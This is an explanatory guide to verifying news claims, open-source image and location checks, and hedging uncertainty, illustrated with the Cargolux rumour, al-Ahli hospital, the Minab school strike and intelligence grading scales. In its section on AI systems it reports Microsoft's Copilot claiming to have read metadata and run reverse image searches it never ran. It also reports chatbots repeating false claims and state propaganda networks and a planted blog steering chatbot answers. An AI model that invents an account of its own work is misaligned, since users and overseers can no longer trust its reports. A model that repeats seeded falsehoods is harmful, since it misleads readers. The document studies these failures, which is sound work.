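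On 15 June, Flightradar24 reminded users that when an aircraft leaves its coverage area, the site estimates the position from the shortest route to the destination. The estimate "may be inaccurate", the company said in a post quoted by Air Cargo News. An icon over Iran could therefore show only an estimated position. The company also warned that GPS jamming was putting bad data on its map. On the same day, Cargolux said that none of its flights used Iranian airspace and that it knew the exact position of its aircraft at all times, according to Chronicle.lu.

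The British newspaper *The Telegraph* nevertheless ran the story on 17 June, and the Australian site News.com.au carried it too. In Hong Kong, The Standard's *Mysterious disappearance of Chinese cargo flights near Iran raises questions* credited tracking data reported by *The Telegraph* and Fox News. It said the planes had disappeared "from radar", which sounds like a separate and more official source than a public website. By then, someone searching for the story could find it in respectable outlets on three continents.

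Talbot and Olson (2025) report in *AI False Claims Monitor* that their company, NewsGuard, tested 11 leading chatbots six days after the claim first appeared. It asked them whether Flightradar24's data showed that China had sent cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran, and six repeated the claim as fact. Perplexity's automated account on X treated copies as independent reports, telling users, "Multiple credible reports confirm that a Chinese cargo plane recently landed in Iran."

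NewsGuard searched Flightradar24's records for the flight numbers in the screenshots and found that none of the flights had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace, which Flightradar24 confirmed by email. These two checks overlap because both rely on Flightradar24's data. Cargolux's denial had a separate basis, its own tracking systems, although the airline had an interest in denying the story. The evidence against the claim was still much better than the evidence for it, which was a misread map.

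Weighting pages by the outlet's reputation wouldn't have prevented the chatbots' error. NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, gives News.com.au 100 out of 100 and *The Telegraph* 75. A good outlet earns its reputation mostly from stories it checked, so that reputation is much weaker evidence for a story it copied.

Talbot and Olson blame repetition, arguing that chatbots usually reflect "what is most widespread online, not what is most accurate". This is plausible, and Perplexity's reference to "multiple" reports supports it. But NewsGuard didn't test whether the answers changed with the number of copies. Some chatbots may have relied on a single article in *The Telegraph*, or may have accepted the question's premise. Five of the 11 didn't repeat the claim as fact, even though the same stories were online.

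Assistants can sometimes trace a claim to its origin. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed an online petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited petition data. Like an editor, an assistant can check which source each page credits, which page appeared first, and whether the pages share an unusual figure or the same quotation. It should then count origins instead of pages. This method will fail when a site copies without credit, or when two outlets each quote an unnamed official who may be the same person. In those cases, the assistant can at least avoid writing "multiple reports confirm".

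### Flooded and sparse search results

Unlike the newspapers in the Cargolux story, some publishers produce copies in order to mislead. In *Trusting chatbots for news?*, McKenzie Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's coverage of AI and foreign influence, told Oppenheimer that Russia and Iran have created hundreds of websites that pose as local news outlets. She said their operators publish enough false material to influence what chatbots tell users, and that chatbots increasingly rely on it.

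Such a network exploits the mistake of counting publications instead of independent sources. A government can invent a hundred local newspapers, each with its own name and design, and publish a differently worded article in each, but together the articles are no better evidence than a single statement from that government. A human reader might get suspicious on noticing that a newspaper has no staff, address or local stories, but a model that receives two paragraphs from the site has much less information to judge it by.

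Sadeghi gave no figures in the column for how much these sites change chatbots' answers, and some evidence suggests that flooding often fails. In NPR's July 2026 test, popular chatbots rejected most of the false stories from Russia, China and Iran that researchers put to them. Those stories had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so reporters and fact-checkers had had months to respond to some of them. When people asked about Cargolux in the first week, reporters and fact-checkers had had only days.

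Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse, according to NPR. Wack and other researchers also found that adding fact-checking articles to models' training data may greatly improve their answers on these questions. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, Bothell, has seen chatbots with web search find a debunking that existed only in Turkish. One good page can be enough for an accurate answer if the system finds it and the model gives it proper weight.

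When there are no reliable sources on a topic, a single page can be enough to mislead an AI system. *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (OECD, 2026) describes how a BBC journalist published one blog post full of invented facts, which ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated as true. Other pages were unlikely to contradict these claims because the journalist had made them up. An assistant should therefore treat the lack of contradiction as a sign that nobody else has looked into the claim, not as agreement. It should tell the user that one blog makes the claim and that it found no other source. The OECD, which keeps a database of AI incidents, labels its summary of this one as AI-generated, so anyone who wants to rely on the details should check the journalist's own account.

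### When AI text becomes a source

An assistant does not witness events itself. If it summarises three documents about Telmar, the summary is not a fourth source, however confident it sounds, so it multiplies the odds by 1. People can easily forget this once the text appears outside the chat. Perplexity's reply about the cargo plane, for instance, was a public post on X, and Sadeghi says that most leading chatbots now include social media in their searches. Another assistant could therefore have found the post and counted it as one more report.

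The US military apparently came close to acting on this kind of mistake in spring 2026. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN reporters Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported that an intelligence report circulated across the military during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

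According to *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026), which summarizes CNN's account, an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and drew a conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into an intelligence report, which the military distributed widely. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

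The second use of AI probably did the most damage, because a chatbot's answer no longer looks like one once it is in the format of an intelligence report. It looks like the work of people who have weighed their sources. A reader who learned that the report drew on both public records and intercepts might also think two independent kinds of evidence agreed about the cargo, when the identification was the chatbot's error. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single set of standards for checking the tools' output.

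The news story about the intelligence report needs the same scrutiny as the report itself. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP story, attributed everything to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A Defense Department official told Ornedo's outlet, the Daily Beast, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports, which neither confirms nor denies the story. All of these accounts go back to two CNN reporters and their anonymous sources.

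The long quotation in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) shows that CNN was fairly precise about who had told it what. Four people described plans to intercept the ship. Two of the four said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, along with another person, said military planes were in the air. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Slashdot and the Daily Beast put the near-war in their headlines without attributing the claim to anyone.

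The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credited CNN but introduced two mistakes. It said the analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, but in CNN's account, the report was the analyst's and officials discovered that AI had generated it. It also attributed the detail about the planes to "the two other sources", which increased the number of sources from CNN's three to four.

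## Checking images, video and location with open sources

A photograph or video can give a reporter evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's word, but its caption is a claim like any other. Suppose someone posts a short video of a burning market with the words "Telmar, Tuesday morning". The fire may be real even if the market is in another country and burned three years ago. Looking for signs of editing won't reveal the false caption, because nobody altered the video. An investigator has to work out where and when it was filmed.

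The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published a manual for this work in 2022, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, partly for people whose evidence may end up in court. It describes six phases (searching, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis), which investigators are meant to repeat as new material raises new questions. Reporters usually keep fewer records, but they make much the same checks.

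### From the first copy to a published finding

An investigator starts by looking for earlier copies. A reverse image search compares the colours, shapes and textures of a picture with those of pictures online. For a video, the investigator can search with individual frames. If the Telmar video turns up in a post from 2023, the caption is false and no further checks are needed. If nothing turns up, the investigator has learned much less. OHCHR prefers the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online", because somebody may have deleted the original or shared it earlier in a private group. The investigator also checks the account that posted the video. If its owner has spent the week posting from another continent, they probably didn't film the market.

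The investigator should save the material early, since platforms often remove graphic videos and users delete their own posts. For evidence that may go to court, OHCHR's minimum is the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. OHCHR also recommends recording a hash value, a string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing even one pixel produces a different string, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the investigator saved it, though not that the video was genuine when it was saved.

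To work out where the video was filmed, the investigator looks for the same arrangement of landmarks in satellite images. Suppose the video shows a market with a minaret, a bend in the road, a row of five trees and a water tower. Thousands of towns have a minaret, so that match alone is very weak evidence. But if each feature would match one market in 20 by chance, and the features are independent, all four would match only one market in 160,000. Chance matches are more common than that in practice, because towns in the same region tend to look alike. The investigator should also look for mismatches. If satellite images show a large building beside the market that should be visible in the video but isn't, the video probably comes from somewhere else.

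Shadows can give the time of day:

tan(sun's angle above the horizon) = height of an object ÷ length of its shadow

A 3-metre pole with a 3-metre shadow on level ground means the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. If Telmar is 35 degrees north of the equator and the date is close to the March equinox, the sun reaches that height about two hours before and about two hours after solar noon. Morning shadows there point north-west and afternoon shadows north-east, so the shadow's direction shows whether it was morning or afternoon.

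Shadows are much weaker evidence of the day. Monday's shadows are almost identical to Tuesday's, so a video of a fire on Monday would pass the same test. The investigator needs evidence that distinguishes the two days, such as a difference in the weather or a satellite image from Monday evening that shows the market with its roof still on. Cameras also store the date, and sometimes the coordinates, in the file's metadata. But platforms often strip this information or replace it with details of their own copy, and anyone with the right software can edit it.

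Investigators can also compare a video with other footage of the same event. If the flash of an explosion comes two seconds before the bang, the camera was almost 700 metres away, and this distance should match the camera position that the investigator worked out from landmarks. Some events leave no footage to compare. OHCHR warns that people without phones or good connections appear less often in online material, and that sexual violence in private places is harder to find there than events such as evictions.

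Finally, the investigator publishes the coordinates, the matching landmarks and the reasoning, so that anyone can open the satellite image and compare the trees.

### The explosion at al-Ahli hospital

At 6.59 pm on 17 October 2023, something exploded in the grounds of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City, where many people had taken shelter. Gaza's health ministry blamed an Israeli air strike. The Israeli military later blamed a misfired rocket from Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas. Islamic Jihad denied responsibility.

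Just over two hours after the explosion, the top headline on the New York Times website was "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinian Officials Say", according to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023). The headline names its source only after the accusation, an order Reuters told its reporters to avoid. Almost two hours later, editors removed "Israeli" and added Israel's account. At 4.28 pm in New York, they also changed "strike" to "blast", which fits either explanation.

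In a note published on 23 October, the newspaper's editors pointed out that their first reports had attributed the claim, but admitted that the early coverage "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and had not made clear that nobody could immediately verify them. So although the claim was attributed, readers got the wrong idea of how much anyone knew.

Investigators outside Gaza had to work mostly from images. A day after the explosion, Bellingcat's *Identifying Possible Crater from Gaza Hospital Blast* (2023) gave the coordinates of an apparent impact crater that its researchers had found in an Instagram video, and called the analysis preliminary. Justin Bronk, a military researcher quoted in BBC News' *Gaza hospital* (2023), said it looked as though part of a failed rocket had hit the car park and started a fuel fire, but that it was hard to be sure so early. The experts AFP interviewed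 for *Uncertainty still surrounds Gaza hospital strike* (2023) did not definitively rule out any scenario.

The argument soon centred on Al Jazeera's live broadcast, which showed a light rising in the night sky, veering and breaking apart, followed seconds later by an explosion at the hospital. AP's *Rocket from Gaza most likely caused hospital explosion* relied heavily on this video, and Israeli and American officials cited it too. Within hours of AP's publication on 21 October, an open-source analyst pointed to footage from a fixed camera in Bat Yam, an Israeli town 62 kilometres from the hospital. This footage clearly showed that the object was much farther from the hospital than it had seemed. It had been launched from Israel, and its remains had fallen there.

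The mistake was easy to make because a single camera shows the direction of a light in the sky but not its distance. With two cameras, a line can be drawn from each towards the object, which is where the lines cross. Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Disinformation*, published in February 2024 by a research group that reconstructs violent events in 3D models, used this method frame by frame. It put the mid-air explosion 5 kilometres up and 5.7 kilometres from the hospital. Falling debris would have needed about 31 seconds to reach the ground, but the hospital explosion came eight seconds after the one in the air. Even if the mid-air explosion had driven the debris downward, the debris would have had to average more than 600 metres a second to land in that time. The New York Times put the object closer, about two miles from the hospital, according to The Daily Beast's *Key Video in Gaza Hospital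 Bombing Doesn’t Show What Caused Blast*, but also concluded that it probably didn't cause the hospital explosion.

Several news organisations and governments had relied on the same Al Jazeera video to assess the Gaza hospital explosion, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Biesecker's *New AP analysis of last month's deadly Gaza hospital explosion* explained that AP's conclusion held without the video. Three other videos showed militants firing rockets toward the hospital seconds before the explosion, including a barrage of at least 17, and the damage was too light for an Israeli air strike. CNN also set the Al Jazeera video aside and kept its finding, as Xiong, Melwani and colleagues reported in *Revisiting a key video used to assess the Gaza hospital blast*. AP used the words "most likely" for its conclusion both before and after it set the video aside. Losing a major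 piece of evidence should normally lower confidence at least a little, though AP had also gathered new evidence by then.

Human Rights Watch (2023) and Forensic Architecture then came to different conclusions:

| Question | Human Rights Watch, November 2023 | Forensic Architecture, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What exploded in mid-air? | Probably an Israeli interceptor missile, too far away to matter | The same |
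| What hit the hospital grounds? | Apparently a rocket of a kind Palestinian armed groups commonly use | Inconclusive |
| What caused the fire? | Rocket propellant, and perhaps other fuel | Not propellant from the 17 rockets, which had burned out |
| Who fired it? | Undetermined | Undetermined |

The best evidence in the Human Rights Watch report counts against a bomb or an artillery shell. The crater was about 90 centimetres long, 60 wide and at most 40 deep, far too small for a large bomb dropped from the air. A video filmed 160 metres away also recorded the sound of a munition with a motor, which bombs and artillery shells don't have. But the organisation couldn't visit the site or examine any fragments, though Gaza's authorities appeared to have collected some. One Hamas official promised to show them to the world, and another said the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". Human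 Rights Watch replied that large parts of a munition typically survive.

Forensic Architecture disputes the idea that leftover propellant from the barrage did most of the damage. Its researchers tracked all 17 visible rockets and found that they stopped flaring about 4 kilometres west of the hospital, at similar speeds. An unnamed aerospace expert told them that a rocket motor is highly unlikely to stop burning with fuel left inside. This weakens the propellant explanation, but it doesn't rule out a rocket that the cameras missed, and it doesn't explain the small crater or the sound of a motor. The evidence therefore supports "probably a rocket" better than it supports blaming a particular group or barrage.

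### A missile beside a school in Minab

New Lines Magazine's *The Bombing of an Iranian School* describes how its writer located a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, that was struck on 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran. A source had said that the school was beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base on Resalat Boulevard. The writer searched along the boulevard on Google Earth and OpenStreetMap for about 30 minutes, matching large trees and the building's outline with a video of the ruins. Someone on Telegram had already matched the trees, the building and the pattern of the curb, which helped the writer confirm the location.

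A short video then appeared of a missile hitting a building in the same compound. Frankel of the Associated Press reported that the agency had independently geolocated the video. The agency found that the camera was next to the school and that smoke was already rising from the school's direction. A flat-roofed building and power lines in the video were consistent with satellite images.

NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) considered the video authentic rather than AI-generated, partly because a sign at a clinic entrance matched known details of the compound, and fakes from the war rarely showed obscure real places. This evidence will become weaker as video generators improve, and a forger could copy a sign from a photograph. The video also matches satellite images of the damage, which is harder to fake.

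Bellingcat researcher Trevor Ball identified the missile as an American Tomahawk, a weapon that only the United States was known to have in this war. According to Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran*, the New York Times compared Iranian photographs of missile fragments with the portal's pictures from Yemen and found the same components. The match shows what kind of missile the fragments came from, but readers have to rely on Iran's account of where it found them.

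President Trump said Iran was responsible, as Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026) reported in a fact-check. He also said Iran might have Tomahawks but did not explain how, and no US official offered evidence for this, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The same investigation found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that included the school.

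The case against the United States is strong, but part of it is inference. The video shows a Tomahawk striking a neighbouring building, not the school. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* notes that a later video doesn't show the school either, because it covers only the southern part of the base. Bellingcat asked Iran's foreign ministry why it had released footage of only part of the strike and got no reply before publication. US Central Command told Bellingcat in March that its own investigation was still under way. A careful account would therefore state as fact that a Tomahawk hit the compound, and give the pattern of strikes as the reason for thinking the same attack destroyed the school.

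### How Airwars publishes claims with grades

A newsroom that can't yet establish what happened may hold the story or publish it with a warning. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, publishes the allegation with a grade and an archive of the sources behind it. Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023) gives the criteria that it applies to explosive weapons in Gaza:

| Grade | Criterion |
|---|---|
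| Confirmed | A specific belligerent has accepted responsibility for killing or injuring non-combatants or allied forces in the incident |
| Fair | Two or more sources provide a reasonable level of public reporting, including attribution to a specific belligerent; in Gaza, one source naming a belligerent is enough if the incident is credible |
| Weak | Corroborating sources are missing for either the civilian harm or the likely belligerent, so the entry is a placeholder |
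| Contested | Sources make competing claims of responsibility, or inconclusive evidence supports blaming both sides |
| Discounted | Information that emerged after publication suggests the original sources were wrong, for example because the victims were fighters |

Airwars relaxed the "fair" criterion because local sources in Gaza rarely name Israeli forces and often assume that readers know who is carrying out the strikes. This reasonably reflects how people there talk, but it makes the grade easier to earn. A separate label, the strike status, partly makes up for this. It is "declared" if a belligerent has explicitly accepted responsibility, "likely" if at least two sources blame the same belligerent, "contested" if sources disagree or blame nobody, and "single source claim" if only one source blames a belligerent.

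One record from October 2023 shows why both labels are useful. The Palestine Red Crescent reported that Israeli bombing had hurt its paramedics as they treated people at two bombed homes. Airwars (2023) lists five injured, grades the harm "fair", and labels the strike status "single source claim". The labels show that the evidence for the injuries is better than the evidence about who caused them. An assistant that reported only "Airwars recorded five people injured by Israel" would lose that distinction.

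The word "confirmed" could mislead readers who don't know the criteria. The label requires an admission, so a belligerent can keep an incident out of that category by denying it, however good the evidence. For example, the Telmar strike would not be "confirmed" even after investigators had found matching bomb fragments and flight records. The criteria for "fair" also count sources whether or not they are independent, although readers can look through the archive and judge for themselves.

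"Contested" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The air force's denial in Telmar probably wouldn't be enough for that harm grade, because the air force didn't blame anyone else. In Airwars' own example of a contested incident, some sources blame a misfired Hamas rocket and others an Israeli air strike, which is very close to the dispute over al-Ahli.

Airwars still used casualty ranges and grades for the 2026 Iran war (Airwars, 2026). It now also lets readers see some sources before its researchers have finished assessing them. Airwars' *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026) states that the events they describe are still under analysis, and an assistant that retrieved a source from the library would need to pass on that warning.

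### How AI systems do at these checks

Many people now ask AI assistants to check pictures, as users of the social network X did with Grok, its built-in assistant, during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. AFP's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reported that Grok misidentified old footage of Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan air base. Grok also said that footage of a burning building in Nepal "likely" showed Pakistan's military response. Finding an earlier copy of the Khartoum footage would have exposed the first error without any analysis of runways or aircraft.

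The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, tested how well chatbots trace pictures. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), its researchers gave seven models ten real news photographs and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 answers, or 5%, correctly identified the place, date and photographer. The best model, GPT-5, did so just over a quarter of the time. A fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search.

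Most of the models described the picture in words and searched the web for that description, rather than searching for the image itself. One ChatGPT model mistook an earthquake-damaged kitchen in Morocco for a shelled one in Ukraine, because its description, "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen", fits both. Grok identified a photograph of floods in Valencia as Venice after giving too much weight to a "Venice Beach" T-shirt. GPT-5 sometimes appeared to search for the image itself, and linked to pages that contained it, but not consistently.

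Models are better at working out an unfamiliar place from visual clues. In June 2025, Bellingcat ran 500 tests using 25 of its staff's holiday photographs, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did best. Google Lens, an ordinary image search tool, still beat most of the AI models. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes a second round two months later, which used 20 of the photographs and scored answers from 0 (no attempt) to 10 (an accurate and specific location). Google's AI Mode scored highest and was the only model to identify the Dutch beach town of Noordwijk from a hotel and a Ferris wheel. Two versions of GPT-5 chose a beach in France. GPT-5 was also considerably worse overall than o4-mini-high, so newer models aren't always better at geolocation.

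This is a large advance on Bing and Bard, two early chatbots. In an experiment published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, they needed extensive prompting to find a spot even when testers gave them the city. But results on holiday photographs may not carry over to war footage, where smoke and rubble can hide the landmarks and people may try to mislead the model about the location.

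When asked whether AI made an image, assistants sometimes reject real ones and sometimes accept fakes. Every model in the Tow Center's test called at least one of the ten real photographs AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. GPT-5 rejected a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza, saying it had found no copy in the news media, and so treated a failed search as evidence of forgery. The test included no fakes, so a model that always answered "real" would have made no mistakes on this question. AFP found that Gemini vouched for an AI-generated woman and invented details about her identity, and that Grok called an AI-generated video of a giant anaconda "genuine".

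Calling a real picture fake can harm the people who published it. AFP's *Grok, is that Gaza?* describes how users accused the French newspaper Libération of manipulation after Grok gave the wrong origin for a photograph from Gaza.

In the most serious failure in the Tow Center's test, Microsoft's Copilot made up an investigation. Asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, it said it had read the metadata, run three reverse image searches and used Bellingcat's tool for analysing shadows. It concluded that a "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The file had no such metadata. Publishing the steps makes an investigation more trustworthy only if someone carried them out, so an assistant should list only searches and measurements that its tools have run. Ideally, the system would show a log of them, because the model's account of its work may be made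 up.

These scores are from August 2025, and current models are probably better at many of the tasks, but the old errors have not disappeared. In March 2026, *Risks of AI's confidently wrong 'facts'* (McClure, 2026) described people asking about a photograph of graves dug for the children killed in Minab. Gemini and Grok reportedly identified it as showing a disaster in Turkey or Indonesia, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493*, although researchers had verified it as authentic. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found in August that several models still gave wrong answers about fake content even after it had published corrections.

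Investigators still find the models useful for clues. Foeke Postma, who ran Bellingcat's tests, told the Tow Center that the models sometimes pick out signs, plants or building styles that he might have missed. Most of them could also read out-of-focus shop signs in a photograph of a protest in Los Angeles, and used them to find the street. A user who is given a street name can open a map and compare the buildings, which isn't possible if the assistant's only answer is that the picture is "real".

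## Wording uncertainty so that readers understand it

Reporters and investigators often finish their checks without a definite answer. They then have to tell readers how sure they are, usually with a hedge, a word or phrase that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim. Hedges such as "reportedly" and "probably" have quite different meanings, but many writers use them interchangeably.

### What each hedge tells the reader

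Suppose the reporter in Telmar isn't ready to write "An air force plane bombed the market." Four common hedges would change the sentence like this:

| Sentence | What it tells the reader | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "An air force plane reportedly bombed the market." | Somebody else says so | Who says so, and whether the writer believes them |
| "The agency could not independently verify that an air force plane bombed the market." | The agency has no confirmation of its own | Whether anyone tried to get it |
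| "An air force plane probably bombed the market." | The writer thinks it more likely than not | How likely, and on what evidence |
| "An air force plane appears to have bombed the market." | The writer infers it from evidence | What the evidence is |

"Reportedly" is the least useful of these words. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent complained that the word by itself "carries no evaluative weight whatsoever". The scores of reports he and his colleagues handled each day ranged from almost certain truth to almost certain nonsense. "Witnesses said" is about as short and at least identifies the kind of source.

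Newsrooms use "could not independently verify" when a reporter looked and found nothing, when the reporter had no way to look, and when nobody tried. Only a search that found nothing is evidence about the claim. Suppose a reporter thinks Telmar's death toll has a 50% chance of being correct, and a visit to the morgue would confirm a correct toll 90% of the time and never confirm a wrong one. If the reporter visits and can't confirm the toll, the estimate should fall to 9%. If nobody visits, it should stay at 50%. A reporter who was turned away can make that clear by writing "Soldiers kept the agency's reporter out of the morgue." An AI assistant that has run one web search should likewise write that it found no confirmation in that search, because "could not verify" suggests a more thorough effort.

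Kent also disliked "appears" and "seems", because writers who use them rarely say to whom something appears true, or why. His objection is a little harsh, since investigators who work from video and satellite images often have to infer what happened. They can avoid the problem by stating the evidence: "Fragments in the crater match a bomb that only the air force uses, so an air force plane probably bombed the market."

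A hedge can also cover too much or too little of a sentence. "The air force reportedly killed 31 people in the market" contains claims about the death toll, who was responsible and where it happened, and readers can't tell which of them the writer doubts. Splitting the sentence lets the writer hedge only the claims in doubt. An assistant also has to be careful about replacing one hedge with another. If a news agency wrote "reportedly" because it had formed no view, an assistant that writes "probably" gives its user an estimate that the agency didn't make.

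### The odds behind a word

Even "probably" means different things to different people. In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility." A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent, who had worked on the estimate, how likely that meant an attack was. Kent said he had meant about a 65 percent chance, which startled the official, whose staff had assumed a much lower one. When Kent asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

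Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a table that tied phrases to odds. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. They had started with 11 grades but cut them to five because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. They reserved "possible" for important things whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned phrases such as "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility".

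Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision. He conceded their one strong point, that many readers will take the words loosely however carefully the writer chose them. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

American agencies now have an official scale. It is part of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms:

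| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

A reader who knows the scale can tell roughly what the analyst meant, but the bands are wide. "Unlikely" covers both a 20% chance and a 45% chance, which call for very different precautions. Kent had already noticed that calling a 30% chance "unlikely" sounds more dismissive than the writer usually intends. Analysts may also ignore the scale. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments said in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used it, and called it restrictive and cumbersome.

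Most news readers have never seen the table, so a newsroom or an assistant would gain little by using it without explaining it. Putting the number beside the word, as in "probably (about 70%)", avoids this problem. But a number also implies that there were grounds for choosing 70 over 60, and a reporter with two witnesses and a denial usually has no such grounds.

### Likelihood and confidence

ICD 203 also bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Likelihood is the probability that something happened or will happen, while confidence reflects the strength of the basis for that estimate, including the quantity and quality of the sources.

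Suppose an investigator hears three witnesses on Tuesday evening and estimates a 70% chance that the air force bombed Telmar. Three weeks later, a second investigator has studied flight records, bomb fragments and dated videos, finds that they partly conflict, and also estimates 70%. One good flight record could move the first estimate to 20% or 95%, but would hardly change the second, which already takes such records into account. Someone deciding whether to act now or wait for more evidence needs to know how much new evidence could change the estimate.

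A sentence that states both likelihood and confidence is easy to misread. "We have low confidence that the air force probably bombed the market" could make a reader think that the air force probably didn't. Senior officials complained about such sentences, according to a National Intelligence University paper based on information up to April 2019. Two sentences are clearer: "The air force probably bombed the market. We have low confidence in this, because it relies on three witnesses who had already talked to each other."

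Likelihood and confidence are still related, because an analyst with thin evidence has no basis for near certainty. In the paper's example of a nonsensical judgment, an analyst says that the imaginary country of Sylvania "almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and then states low confidence. Even after the 2015 rule, agencies disagreed about what should count towards confidence, and most of their products seemed to default to "moderate". The explanation after "because" is therefore usually more useful to a reader than the confidence label.

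News organisations rarely make this distinction, although it would often help them. For example, after the Associated Press set aside the Al Jazeera video of the al-Ahli explosion, it could have kept its phrase "most likely" and added a separate sentence on how the evidence had changed.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services also grade individual reports as they come in. Many use the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. The version in NATO's *AJP-2*, the alliance's intelligence doctrine, has a number for the information and a letter for the source:

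| Number | How credible the information is | Letter | How reliable the source is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | A | Completely reliable |
| 2 | Probably true | B | Usually reliable |
| 3 | Possibly true | C | Fairly reliable |
| 4 | Doubtful | D | Not usually reliable |
| 5 | Improbable | E | Unreliable |
| 6 | No basis for a judgment | F | No basis for a judgment |

A report that is probably true and comes from a usually reliable source gets the grade B2. NATO wants analysts to choose the letter and the number independently, because a source's general reliability doesn't determine whether a particular statement is true. In Telmar, an analyst might have graded the health office's death toll of 31 as B2 on Tuesday. Once burial records showed 19 deaths, the analyst would have changed the grade to B5, even if the office was still usually reliable. A video from an unknown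 account could be graded F1 if other footage and satellite images confirmed it.

The grades F and 6 mean that the analyst has no basis for a judgment, as with an account that has never posted before. They are not the lowest ratings on the scale. An assistant that dismisses such an account as unreliable is treating a lack of information as evidence of a bad record.

Grade 1 gives less assurance than it seems to, because "confirmed by other sources" describes how many sources agree, while the grades below it describe how likely the information is to be true. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked what an analyst should do when a few sources confirm each other about something highly improbable. The other sources may also be repeating the same report. NATO warns that several agencies may pass on a single source's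 report, creating circular reporting.

In practice, people don't keep the two grades separate. Samet, a US Army researcher, tested 37 captains who were finishing a course for intelligence officers. Only about a quarter treated a source's reliability and a report's accuracy as independent, and the rest assumed the two closely matched. The officers also attached widely different probabilities to the same grades. In an earlier army field exercise that Samet describes, 87% of the graded reports had matching letters and numbers, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2, so the scale's 36 possible combinations were of little use.

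Samet suggested replacing the pair of ratings with a single number for how likely the report is to be true, taking the source's record into account. That might suit a commander who has to act on the report. But a news reader may hear about the same source again, so it helps to know whether the doubt concerns the source or only this claim. A writer can say this without a code: "The health office's earlier tolls have held up, but nobody has checked this one."

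### How readers react to uncertainty

Editors and officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

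The range lowered trust in the number slightly, and the sentence lowered it more. Average trust was 4.5 without any warning, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the sentence lowered it by 0.55. Neither had much effect on trust in the people behind the number, though the sentence reduced it slightly.

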